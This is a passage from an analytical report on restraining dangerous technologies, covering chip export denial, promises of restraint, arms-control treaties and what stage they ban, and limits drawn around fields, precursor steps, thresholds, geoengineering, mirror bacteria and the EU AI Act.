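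A project's internal records would be better evidence of how much delay the denial caused. If schedules show that teams stood idle waiting for the denied part, the denial delayed them by at least that long. If the design wasn't ready when the part would have arrived, the denial caused less delay. Investigators could also compare work that needed the denied part with work in the same programme that no supplier controlled. If both ran five years late, the suppliers' refusal probably wasn't the main cause.

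Measuring the effect of the chip controls would require knowing how long Chinese laboratories postponed particular training runs and how much extra they paid for smuggled or rented computing. The partial reopening of 2026 could have served as a test, since a developer held up mainly by a lack of chips should speed up once it gets them, but Beijing's import limits made the results hard to interpret. China's drive for its own chips also goes back to at least 2014, when it set up a national investment fund for the industry, so the controls are not solely responsible for the Chinese chips that exist today. So far, it is fair to conclude that the controls have delayed Chinese laboratories, but nobody knows by how many months.

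### Who gets to refuse

Denial looks unfair when those who already have a technology decide who else may have it. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the nuclear order "nuclear apartheid". Similar complaints predate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. According to work by Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Hatz also reports a concern that a "club" of advanced states controlling AI chips would deepen global inequality.

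One reply is that a state can benefit from doing without a technology if its neighbours do the same. Brazil and Argentina are each safer if neither has the bomb, even if the United States keeps its own. An unequal rule can still leave the weaker party better off than no rule would. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

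This works fairly well for the treaty, because its non-nuclear members agreed to the bargain, get something in return, and have rivals bound by the same promise. It works badly for the chip controls, because China did not agree to them and its main rival keeps the chips.

Some proposals combine denial with restraint by the suppliers themselves. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, would deny key inputs only to states outside the arrangement, while members regulated their own most advanced AI and shared its benefits. *An International Agreement* would require more of the suppliers. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited its own members from conducting very large AI training runs and used export controls to stop outsiders from conducting them. The controls would then protect a limit that the suppliers had also accepted. This would weaken the fairness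 objection but not remove it, because the two leading powers would still run the council that governed everyone.

### Keeping a capability and promising not to use it

A state can also reassure others without giving up the technology or its lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use "restraint" for a strategy in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it gained AI that made this easy. They call using such power to destroy another country's independence "trampling", and they worry that a rival who expected to be trampled might attack first.

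Under this strategy, a state gives up one use of a technology without forgoing the technology itself or denying it to others. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly pledged in 1995 not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members, though four of them included an exception.

The difficulty is making the promise believable. Patell and Guest discuss "tying hands", where a government ensures that it would lose something by breaking its word, for instance by giving it in public. This reassures others only if even an aggressive government would expect to lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. Otherwise such a government could make the promise, wait until it was powerful enough and then break it. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to deter a government that could gain lasting dominance, and American voters may not punish a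 leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when their country benefits.

A sincere promise by one president does little to bind the next, and overwhelming power may change what a leader wants. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, and changing war powers and the rules on who in government may use the systems. They admit that these measures probably wouldn't be enough if a rival were certain that the United States both would gain such power and wanted to use it.

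But a rival is unlikely to be certain that it would be trampled. It may doubt that AI can give anyone that much power, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would want to trample anyone. If the rival put the chance of each at one half, given the ones before, it would put the chance of being trampled at one in eight, and a modest signal might be enough to make an attack look foolish. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to hold only until then.

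Patell and Guest's other route is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. This would be much more convincing than a promise because it would not depend on anyone's intentions. It would also be a different kind of restraint, since a country that can no longer trample its rivals has given up that capability, even if it keeps the AI.

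## Banning development, possession, deployment or use

A government that promises only not to use a weapon can break that promise almost at once, because it still has the weapon. Treaties can guard against this by forbidding an earlier act, such as keeping, making or developing the weapon. But earlier acts are usually harder for other countries to detect, and they look more like ordinary science and industry. The nine treaties below make this trade-off differently. All of them are in force except the test ban.

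| Treaty | What members must not do | What stays lawful | How members check | Reservations barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Use poison gas or biological weapons in war | Making and keeping them | No provision | No |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Place nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons in orbit or elsewhere in space | Missiles that pass through space; other weapons in orbit | Visits to bases on the Moon and other bodies; none for satellites | No |
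| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons | Medical, protective and other peaceful work | Complaints to the UN Security Council | No |
| Environmental Modification Convention (1977) | Turn the environment against another member, with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Research, peaceful use and smaller effects | Complaints to the UN Security Council | No |
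| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons; members must destroy any they have | Industry, medicine, protective research and domestic riot control | Declarations and inspections | Yes, for its main articles |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind permanently | Developing, making and keeping them; lasers that dazzle temporarily | No provision | No |
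| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Carry out any nuclear explosion | Design work and computer simulation | Sensors worldwide; inspections once in force | Yes, for its main articles |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines; members must destroy any they have | Anti-vehicle mines; a few mines for training | Yearly reports; fact-finding missions | Yes |
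| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons | Civil nuclear energy | Inspections of nuclear material | Yes |

The Biological Weapons Convention does not list use among the acts it forbids, but in 1996 its members agreed that it bans use as well.

### From use back to development

Breakout is the step from apparent compliance to having a forbidden weapon ready. A treaty gives its members real protection only if

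time to notice + time to respond < time to break out

A ban on use alone does badly on this test, because an army with full depots can start using the weapons within hours. But it places no burden on civilian industry, and soldiers under attack will notice a violation. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the Geneva Protocol is narrow because governments could not easily tell military chemistry and biology from the civilian kind, and therefore banned only what anyone could observe on a battlefield.

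Reservations narrowed the protocol further. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past attempts to limit weapons, recount that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding them if another country broke it. They were then promising only not to use gas first, and had a reason to keep some for retaliation. This was enough to restrain armies that feared being gassed in return. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not gas them. The protocol did not protect people who could not retaliate, and Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 although both countries had joined it.

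The Outer Space Treaty forbids deploying nuclear weapons in orbit, but not developing them. It does not provide for inspecting satellites, because American officials thought their intelligence services could detect a violation. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1966 report that a Soviet programme of bombs in orbit would be "extremely difficult to conceal". In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for destroying satellites but had not put it in orbit. Russia denied this, but development alone would not have broken the treaty.

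If a treaty bans possession, a violator has to build the weapon before using it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that militaries might have held back more in the world wars if they had not already had gas and submarines when the wars began. The drawback is that somebody has to check what each country holds. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off.

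The longer a country would need to replace a weapon, the more time a ban on possessing it gains. Scharre and Lamberth point out that if the banned part were software, a government could reinstall it as soon as inspectors left.

Banning tests works well when tests are easy to detect. The nuclear test ban's sensors picked up all six North Korean nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017. The treaty also bans explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because a country could learn about weapons from those too. The ban is a greater obstacle to a country that wants to trust a new and complicated design than to one building a first, simple bomb. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa built its arsenal after cancelling its test.

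A ban on development applies at the earliest stage and, in theory, leaves the longest time between a violation and a usable technology. But outsiders may see little of what a country is developing, as with biological weapons. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did before it.

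In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, whether governments can solve this problem depends on whether outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and industries use it. If a technology is used everywhere, an inspector examining one weapon will learn about many other things, so governments keep inspectors out.

Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be distinguished from space rockets. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze the number of missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused inspections. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets stood on open pads, so satellites could tell them apart, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspectors.

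Chemical weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian chemicals, but only specialised military units handle them, so inspectors learn little about the rest of an army. Governments accepted inspections, though chemical companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology in a "dead zone" of technologies that are widely used and hard to distinguish from their civilian versions. They expect artificial intelligence to be there too.

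Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period, and rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 of 29 cases. They did the rating themselves, however, and measured whether governments could reach an agreement, not whether anyone held back. This difference matters for anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count them as a failure because talks collapsed three times between 1978 and 1989. (A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.) Scharre and Lamberth count them as a success because both superpowers cancelled their programmes in the 1980s without a treaty. The theory seems to explain which treaties governments can check, but it does not predict which weapons they will forgo.

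### Banning a purpose

Treaties seldom forbid research. The Biological Weapons Convention bans development but not research, and the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly allows research on protection. One reason is that a country has to study anthrax to make a vaccine against it. A ban on research would also be nearly impossible to verify, because the same experiment can serve defence or attack, and inspectors would have to enter laboratories that hold commercial and military secrets.

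Both conventions apply similar reasoning to materials, through the general purpose criterion. Under it, a toxic chemical or a germ counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. For example, doctors inject minute doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms. A clinic can lawfully keep a supply for this treatment, but not a barrel, because no medical use needs that much.

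The criterion's main advantage is that it covers things the drafters had never heard of. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine what members must declare and open to inspection. Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists when attackers used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, but the convention already banned their use as weapons. Members added Novichoks to the schedules the following year. Chlorine is still not listed because waterworks everywhere need it, but Syrian forces still broke the convention when they dropped cylinders of it from helicopters.

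The criterion can also produce odd results. As Scharre and Lamberth note, police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it on enemy troops.

The disadvantage of defining a ban by purpose is that inspectors have to infer the purpose from quantities, equipment and records, and a government can store those records elsewhere. Banning a substance outright would be much simpler to check, but it would close the waterworks and clinics that use it. For weapons that do not exist yet, Scharre and Lamberth think a rule based on a weapon's purpose is more likely to last than one based on technical details, which may change. The blinding-laser protocol, for example, applies only to lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so armies can keep their laser rangefinders.

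### Where "development" begins

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. Under Article V they also agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

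Neither country let the other send inspectors. They relied on satellites and other intelligence, which both promised not to obstruct, so the negotiators had to decide at what point development became visible. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, they understood the ban to apply once a component moved from the laboratory to field testing, because neither side could verify what happened inside the other's laboratories. An American laboratory could build a laser meant for shooting down missiles from space and run it indoors, but it could not test a prototype in space.

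In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that came to include lasers and particle beams. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts". *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) recounts that the statement surprised even the secretary of state, George Shultz, and dismayed Congress and America's allies. Eight days later Shultz announced that the new reading was "fully justified" but that SDI would keep to the old one.

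The two camps agreed about most of the treaty, including when development starts. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, which took Reagan's side, also held that development begins when testing begins. The two camps disagreed about whether the ban on developing mobile and space-based defences covered technologies that did not exist in 1972.

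| A defence using lasers or other new physics | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Field testing at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Field testing in space or on a mobile platform | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Deployment | Forbidden without a further agreement | Forbidden without a further agreement |

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the broad reading. Article II describes an ABM system as one that counters long-range missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer took this to mean only systems made of those components, so the bans in Article V would not apply to anything else. Lasers would come only under Agreed Statement D, an attachment about systems "based on other physical principles". That statement requires talks before either side deploys such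 a system and does not mention testing.

Supporters also defended the broad reading on practical grounds. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* held that it would make research on the new technologies faster and cheaper. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a set of findings by Senate minority staff, warned that the narrow reading would leave the United States unable to respond if the Soviet Union broke out of the treaty.

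Defenders of the narrow reading included John Rhinelander and Raymond Garthoff, who had helped to negotiate the treaty. They replied that Article II defines a system by what it does, and that the word "currently" would be pointless if the definition did not cover later systems. Harbour adds that Agreed Statement D refers to "ABM systems" based on other principles, so the term must include them. On this reading the statement is still needed, because Article V does not limit defences at fixed sites on land.

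The narrow reading was the better one. In June 1972 the Department of State (1972) told President Nixon that the treaty defined an ABM system "in terms of its function", which is hard to reconcile with what its own legal adviser argued thirteen years later. But the broad reading had some basis. The same document's passage on future systems rules out only their deployment and doesn't mention development or tests. The negotiating record was also sparse in places. According to a document published by the Federation of American Scientists, the American delegation asked in May 1971 what a ban on developing mobile systems would rule out, and the Soviet delegation answered eleven months later that there was "a general common understanding on this matter".

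The dispute over one definition had large consequences. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in ballistic missiles. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, Gorbachev wanted a ban on testing space-based elements outside laboratories, Reagan refused, and the deal fell through.

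In 1987 a 300-page study by Sofaer concluded that the ABM Treaty was ambiguous and that the Senate had been misled about it before ratification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. The Senate responded in 1988 by attaching a condition to its next arms treaty that barred presidents from reinterpreting that treaty in ways that contradicted what officials had told senators. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in 2025 President Trump ordered work on interceptors in space.

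Satellites did detect one large violation. In 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 800 kilometres from the nearest border, although the treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989 and promised to dismantle the radar. Banning only what satellites could see worked fairly well for large objects on the ground, but it did not help the two governments agree on what the ban applied to.

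### Early bans and late bans

According to Scharre and Lamberth, the main reason for governments to ban a weapon before anyone has it is that armies do not yet depend on it and no officials inside them have made careers of it. They also give two reasons to wait until governments can see what the weapon does. Governments hesitate to give up a weapon when they don't yet know how useful it will be, and people may not grasp how horrible it is until someone uses it, as happened with poison gas.

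Drafters of early bans can also wrongly predict how a weapon will be used. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. Péczeli (2024) thinks that arms control can manage competition in new technologies but not limit their development.

The date of a ban is separate from the stage it forbids, though the argument often confuses the two. A treaty can be adopted late and forbid an early stage, or the reverse. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids development, although governments had been building such weapons for decades when they adopted it. They adopted the blinding-laser protocol before any army had put such lasers into regular service, but it forbids only use and transfer.

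The Soviet biological programme is the strongest evidence against relying on a ban on development. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

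This is evidence against banning an act that nobody can check. It tells us much less about acting early, because Soviet work on biological weapons went back to the 1920s and powerful people already depended on it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the biological and chemical conventions matter even though countries have violated them. That is probably right, because the conventions give other governments a rule to point to. But the biological convention did not end the American programme, which President Nixon had renounced in 1969, before the treaty existed.

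Chemical weapons provide the best case for a late ban. By 1993 armies had used them for almost eighty years, so everyone knew what they did, and the stocks were physical objects that inspectors could count. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States destroyed the last of it in Kentucky in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's record of destruction covers only the stocks that members declared. Syria joined in 2013, handed over about 1,300 tonnes, and continued to make chemical attacks. Members may demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any site they suspect, but none had done so by the time the declared stocks were gone. Still, destroying nearly all the world's known chemical weapons is a large achievement, and a ban on use alone would have left them in storage.

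The ban on blinding lasers is a favourite example among people who want to ban weapons early. It has held, though Scharre and Lamberth think many armies could build such lasers if they wanted to. Some had begun before the ban. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was offering a portable laser that could injure eyes, and the US Army cancelled its own laser system shortly before governments adopted the protocol banning such weapons. But armies gave up little. Scharre and Lamberth point out that they may still dazzle an enemy temporarily, which does a similar job on the battlefield. The case shows that a narrow early ban can keep a weapon of modest value out of service, but it is weak evidence about weapons that armies badly want.

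In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth counted the Mine Ban Treaty among the largely successful bans. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, and all five had left by late February 2026. Each borders Russia, which never joined. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, because a member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

None of the five had to cheat, because the treaty allows withdrawal with six months' notice. Each gave that notice, so anyone could see the breakout coming. They also had to make or buy new mines, because they had destroyed their stocks. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study cited by *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) require more than four months' notice.

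The withdrawals weaken the claim that a weapon stays banned once people have seen what it does and condemned it. Public horror at mines did not keep these governments in the treaty once they feared an invasion. But an early ban might have done no better. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of retaliation in kind does more than law to keep armies within limits, and Russia, the most likely enemy, was free to use mines whatever its neighbours did. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals.

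On this evidence, governments do best to agree on a ban early and to forbid an act that others can see. The Outer Space Treaty and the laser protocol both do this, and both have held. Banning possession as well is worth the trouble of inspections when a weapon takes a long time to rebuild. A ban on development makes sense from the earliest stage that others can observe, which for the ABM Treaty was when work left the laboratory. This conclusion is tentative because governments tend to accept early bans on weapons they do not much want, so the bans' success may owe more to low demand for the weapons than to timing.

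### What would settle it

We could test these explanations by comparing pairs of weapons that armies valued about equally and could hide about equally well, but that governments banned at different times or stages. There are too few such pairs, and counting more treaties won't show which explanation is right, so the better evidence is probably in the files of the people who made the weapons.

Records of the laser programmes that ended around 1995 could show whether officers wanted the weapons but dropped them because a ban was coming. If so, the case for early bans becomes much stronger. If they had already decided that the lasers were not worth the money, the protocol mostly confirmed that decision.

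It is unclear whether Soviet leaders would have stopped developing biological weapons if they had expected inspections. Russia has never opened its military biological institutes to foreign inspectors, but minutes from the early 1970s might show what the leaders feared. If they expanded the programme because they thought nobody could check, the ban failed for lack of inspections, and a ban on development could work where inspectors have access. If they expected to be exposed and went ahead anyway, inspections would have warned other countries but not prevented the weapons.

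The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty offer a small test of breakout, the rebuilding of a banned arsenal after leaving a treaty. Finnish and Lithuanian officials said in 2025 that production could start in 2026. The time each government takes from deciding to leave to filling its first depot will show how much destroying its old mines delayed its rearmament.

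## Restraining whole fields, single applications or levels of capability

A ban on development can cover one kind of bomb or a whole science. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000). He accepted most of Joy's fears and wrote that they differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how narrowly to define what should be given up.

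Joy's best argument is that a bomb-maker has to mine and refine uranium, whereas anyone can copy the design of a germ or machine that then reproduces itself. Joy did not think defences would help. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed an artificial immune system for the whole biosphere, but Joy thought it might attack the biosphere instead. He also expected little warning, because the step to self-replication might come suddenly, while the last step to the atomic bomb had been large and hard. He therefore saw no alternative to limiting development "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

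Kurzweil replied that there is no single nanotechnology project to cancel. Many teams with different aims are making things smaller, and the biotechnology that could produce a terrible germ had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments. He argued that banning a whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment within fields that continue. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists not develop anything that could replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal was to forbid replicators that carry their own instructions. Under Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to fetch its code from a secure server, which could withhold it. Kurzweil admitted that this can't work for living things, since every cell carries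 its own genome.

Joy never listed what to stop, so Kurzweil was partly attacking a wider proposal than Joy had made. Joy's favourite precedent, the American decision to give up biological weapons, was narrow, because microbiology went on as before. But it also supports Kurzweil's worry, since the Soviet Union hid its weapons programme among civilian institutes. Joy himself wrote that relinquishment gets harder to verify as forbidden work gets harder to distinguish from legitimate work.

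One can put the disagreement as an inequality. A broad line is better than a narrow one if

(chance the narrow line fails − chance the broad line fails) × harm > benefits lost

Joy thought the harm could be extinction, which makes the left side enormous even if the difference in the chances is small. Kurzweil's point about secret work implies that the difference may be zero or negative. His evidence that societies can cope with replicators is weaker. He observed that computer viruses do far less than a thousandth as much harm as computers do good, but people can restore a wiped computer from a backup. The main question is how likely a narrow restriction is to hold as techniques improve.

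### Where a line can go

| Level | What people stop | Example | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | All work in a discipline | Nanotechnology, in the proposal that Kurzweil attacked | Other disciplines |
| Technique | One method, whatever the purpose | Editing embryos that will become children | Editing a patient's own cells |
| Precursor step | Work that is fairly harmless but brings the dangerous step close | Extracting plutonium from civilian reactor fuel | Running the reactors |
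| Application | One use | DDT on crops | DDT against malaria mosquitoes |
| Scale | Large versions of an activity | Large outdoor tests of solar geoengineering | Small tests |
| Measured threshold | Anything above a number | Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller tests |

Restrictions further down the table usually allow more legitimate work, but they need more careful drafting. For example, virologists have argued for over a decade about which experiments count as "gain-of-function" research. A numerical threshold avoids that kind of argument because anyone who can measure the quantity can apply the rule, but it also means that everyone knows exactly how far they may go.

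### 150 kilotons, 300 kilometres, 20%

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit was a compromise, since foreign seismometers could easily detect explosions of that size and the weapons laboratories could continue most of their work below it. It did not take effect until the end of March 1976, and the United States tested several much larger weapons before then. Because designers could not predict yields exactly, the two governments also agreed to overlook one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

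Measuring the yield caused trouble too. In the early 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, using a formula they had worked out for Nevada. But the rock under Nevada absorbs more of the shock than the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. In 1988 each country let the other measure a test at its own site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

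The limit did not stop either country from building weapons above 150 kilotons, because designers could test a large bomb at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield. The American W88 warhead, which entered service around 1990, has an estimated yield about three times the limit. Missiles had also become more accurate, so armies needed less explosive power to destroy a target, and yield became a poorer measure of how dangerous a weapon was.

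The Missile Technology Control Regime is strictest about missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Its founders took 500 kg as the weight of a simple early nuclear warhead, and 300 km as the distance that would matter in a small theatre of war. Manufacturers can trade range against payload. China advertised a range of 280 km for its M-11 missile, but that was with a payload of about 800 kg, and the missile would fly further with 500 kg. India and Russia stated a range of 290 km for their BrahMos cruise missile, then extended the range after India joined the regime in 2016.

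The weight limit was also based on a nuclear warhead. Chemical and biological payloads can be much lighter, so in 1993 the members extended their controls to longer-range missiles regardless of payload. Some large surveillance drones, by contrast, exceed both the range and weight limits even though they fly slowly and return to base. In 2020 the United States decided to treat drones slower than 800 km/h more leniently.

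Inspectors class uranium as highly enriched once 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium has 0.7%. Better centrifuges don't change how much uranium a chain reaction needs. At weapons grade, around 90%, a bare sphere of about 50 kg can sustain one, while at 20% it takes several hundred kilograms, which makes a practical bomb very difficult.

But a plant that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done about nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90%, because a kilogram of 90% uranium contains as much uranium-235 as 4.5 kg of 20% uranium or 127 kg of natural uranium. Research reactors need kilograms of fuel just below the 20% limit, whereas some new power reactors would need tonnes. Scott Kemp and four other physicists and engineers argued in *The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2024) that a tonne or less of this fuel could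 make a usable bomb, and suggested a limit of 10% to 12%.

All three limits began as reasonable proxies for danger. The test and missile limits became less reliable as designers learned to do more with less yield or a lighter warhead. The enrichment limit has remained more reliable because the amount of uranium a bomb needs depends mostly on physics.

### Solar geoengineering and the small experiment

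Most proposals to restrain solar geoengineering would ban its deployment, at least for now. They differ over whether scientists may release small amounts of material outdoors in experiments. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* describes the main proposals.

| Proposal | Deployment | Small outdoor experiments | Public research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity decision (2010) | Countries should consider forbidding it if it may affect biodiversity | Exempt | Not forbidden |
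| Climate Overshoot Commission (2023) | Forbidden if it risks significant harm across borders | Exempt | Not forbidden |
| European Commission's chief scientific advisers (2024) | Forbidden | Exempt | Not forbidden |
| Non-Use Agreement (2022) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| US state bans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Usually not addressed |

The 2010 decision only invites countries to act, and according to SRM360 none has. Some groups nevertheless describe the decision as a moratorium already in force.

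The exemption is easy to defend on physical grounds. A Harvard team planned to release at most about two kilograms of powdered chalk from a balloon, but gave up in 2024 without releasing any. Cooling the planet noticeably would take something like a million tonnes of particles a year, or 500 million times as much. Better particles might reduce that somewhat, but two kilograms will never be enough, because the amount of sunlight to be reflected stays the same. Technical progress can therefore hardly shift the narrow line that the exemption draws.

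Supporters of the Non-Use Agreement think research makes solar geoengineering look like a ready alternative to cutting emissions, and they doubt that governments could ever manage it fairly. Their agreement would therefore also forbid patents and stop international bodies from treating the technology as a normal policy option. History partly supports their concerns. The number of papers rose quickly after Crutzen broke the taboo on publishing, and in 2025 a company called Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. But outdoor experiments stayed very rare for years after the papers multiplied, so one step does not automatically lead to the next.

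The Non-Use Agreement would probably achieve its aim, but the knowledge that small experiments might produce would be lost. SRM360 expects the agreement to have a severe chilling effect on research, while a moratorium with an exemption for research might make it easier for scientists to work by reassuring the public that nobody is deploying anything. No country had adopted the agreement when SRM360 wrote its account.

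The American bans have a different origin. Their sponsors borrow from the "chemtrails" theory that aircraft are already secretly spraying the population. Between 2023 and late July 2026, legislators proposed bans in 37 states and at the federal level. Tennessee passed one in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. SRM360 sees little practical effect from these laws because the activity they target is not happening. But their wording can also cover other activities, as in Tennessee, where the ban on releases meant to affect the weather includes cloud seeding, which several western states use to increase snowfall.

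### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the other form throughout. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (December 2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against making one. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape and might miss it, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but stopped.

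The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They asked scientists not to pursue it and funders not to pay for it. Few people have objected, partly because nobody needs the whole organism. The difficulty is in the precursor steps, several of which are useful in themselves:

- **Mirror-image molecules.** Chemists already make short mirror proteins. The body's enzymes struggle to break these down, so they could make long-lasting drugs, and Adamala's group wants that work to continue.
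- **Mirror enzymes.** In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu in China reported a mirror version of an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA.
- **A mirror ribosome.** The ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror one could turn out large mirror proteins cheaply, and it would remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.
- **Ordinary cells built from non-living parts.** Whoever works out how to start such a cell has a recipe that somebody else could try with mirror parts.

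Scientists disagree most about the mirror ribosome. Those who oppose making one point out that it would bring a mirror cell much closer than a few mirror molecules do. Others reply that a ribosome is not alive and cannot reproduce, that drug developers could use it, and that a cell needs hundreds of other components. Participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 broadly agreed that mirror organisms should not be made, but the question of the ribosome was still open going into 2026.

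Stopping at the ribosome seems the better choice. Forbidding only the finished bacterium is like forbidding only uranium enriched to 90%, since a laboratory could lawfully do most of the work and leave a short last step to someone less careful. That step will get shorter as synthesizing DNA and proteins gets cheaper. Stopping at the ribosome would mean giving up a cheaper way of making some drugs, but chemists can still make them more slowly by other means. The last item on the list is much harder to give up, because research on ordinary artificial cells has many other purposes.

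### AI: forbidding uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest limits on particular uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has prohibited eight practices, including using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons, and building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet. The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring and lets police use live face recognition in public only in narrow circumstances.

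A ban on a use still applies when algorithms improve, because an emotion detector is illegal in an office however well it works. But people can look for a similar use that the wording misses. The emotion ban covers systems that work from biometric data such as faces and voices, and under the Commission's guidelines it doesn't cover systems that judge mood from written text. An employer who can't scan workers' faces might scan their messages instead, if privacy law allows it.

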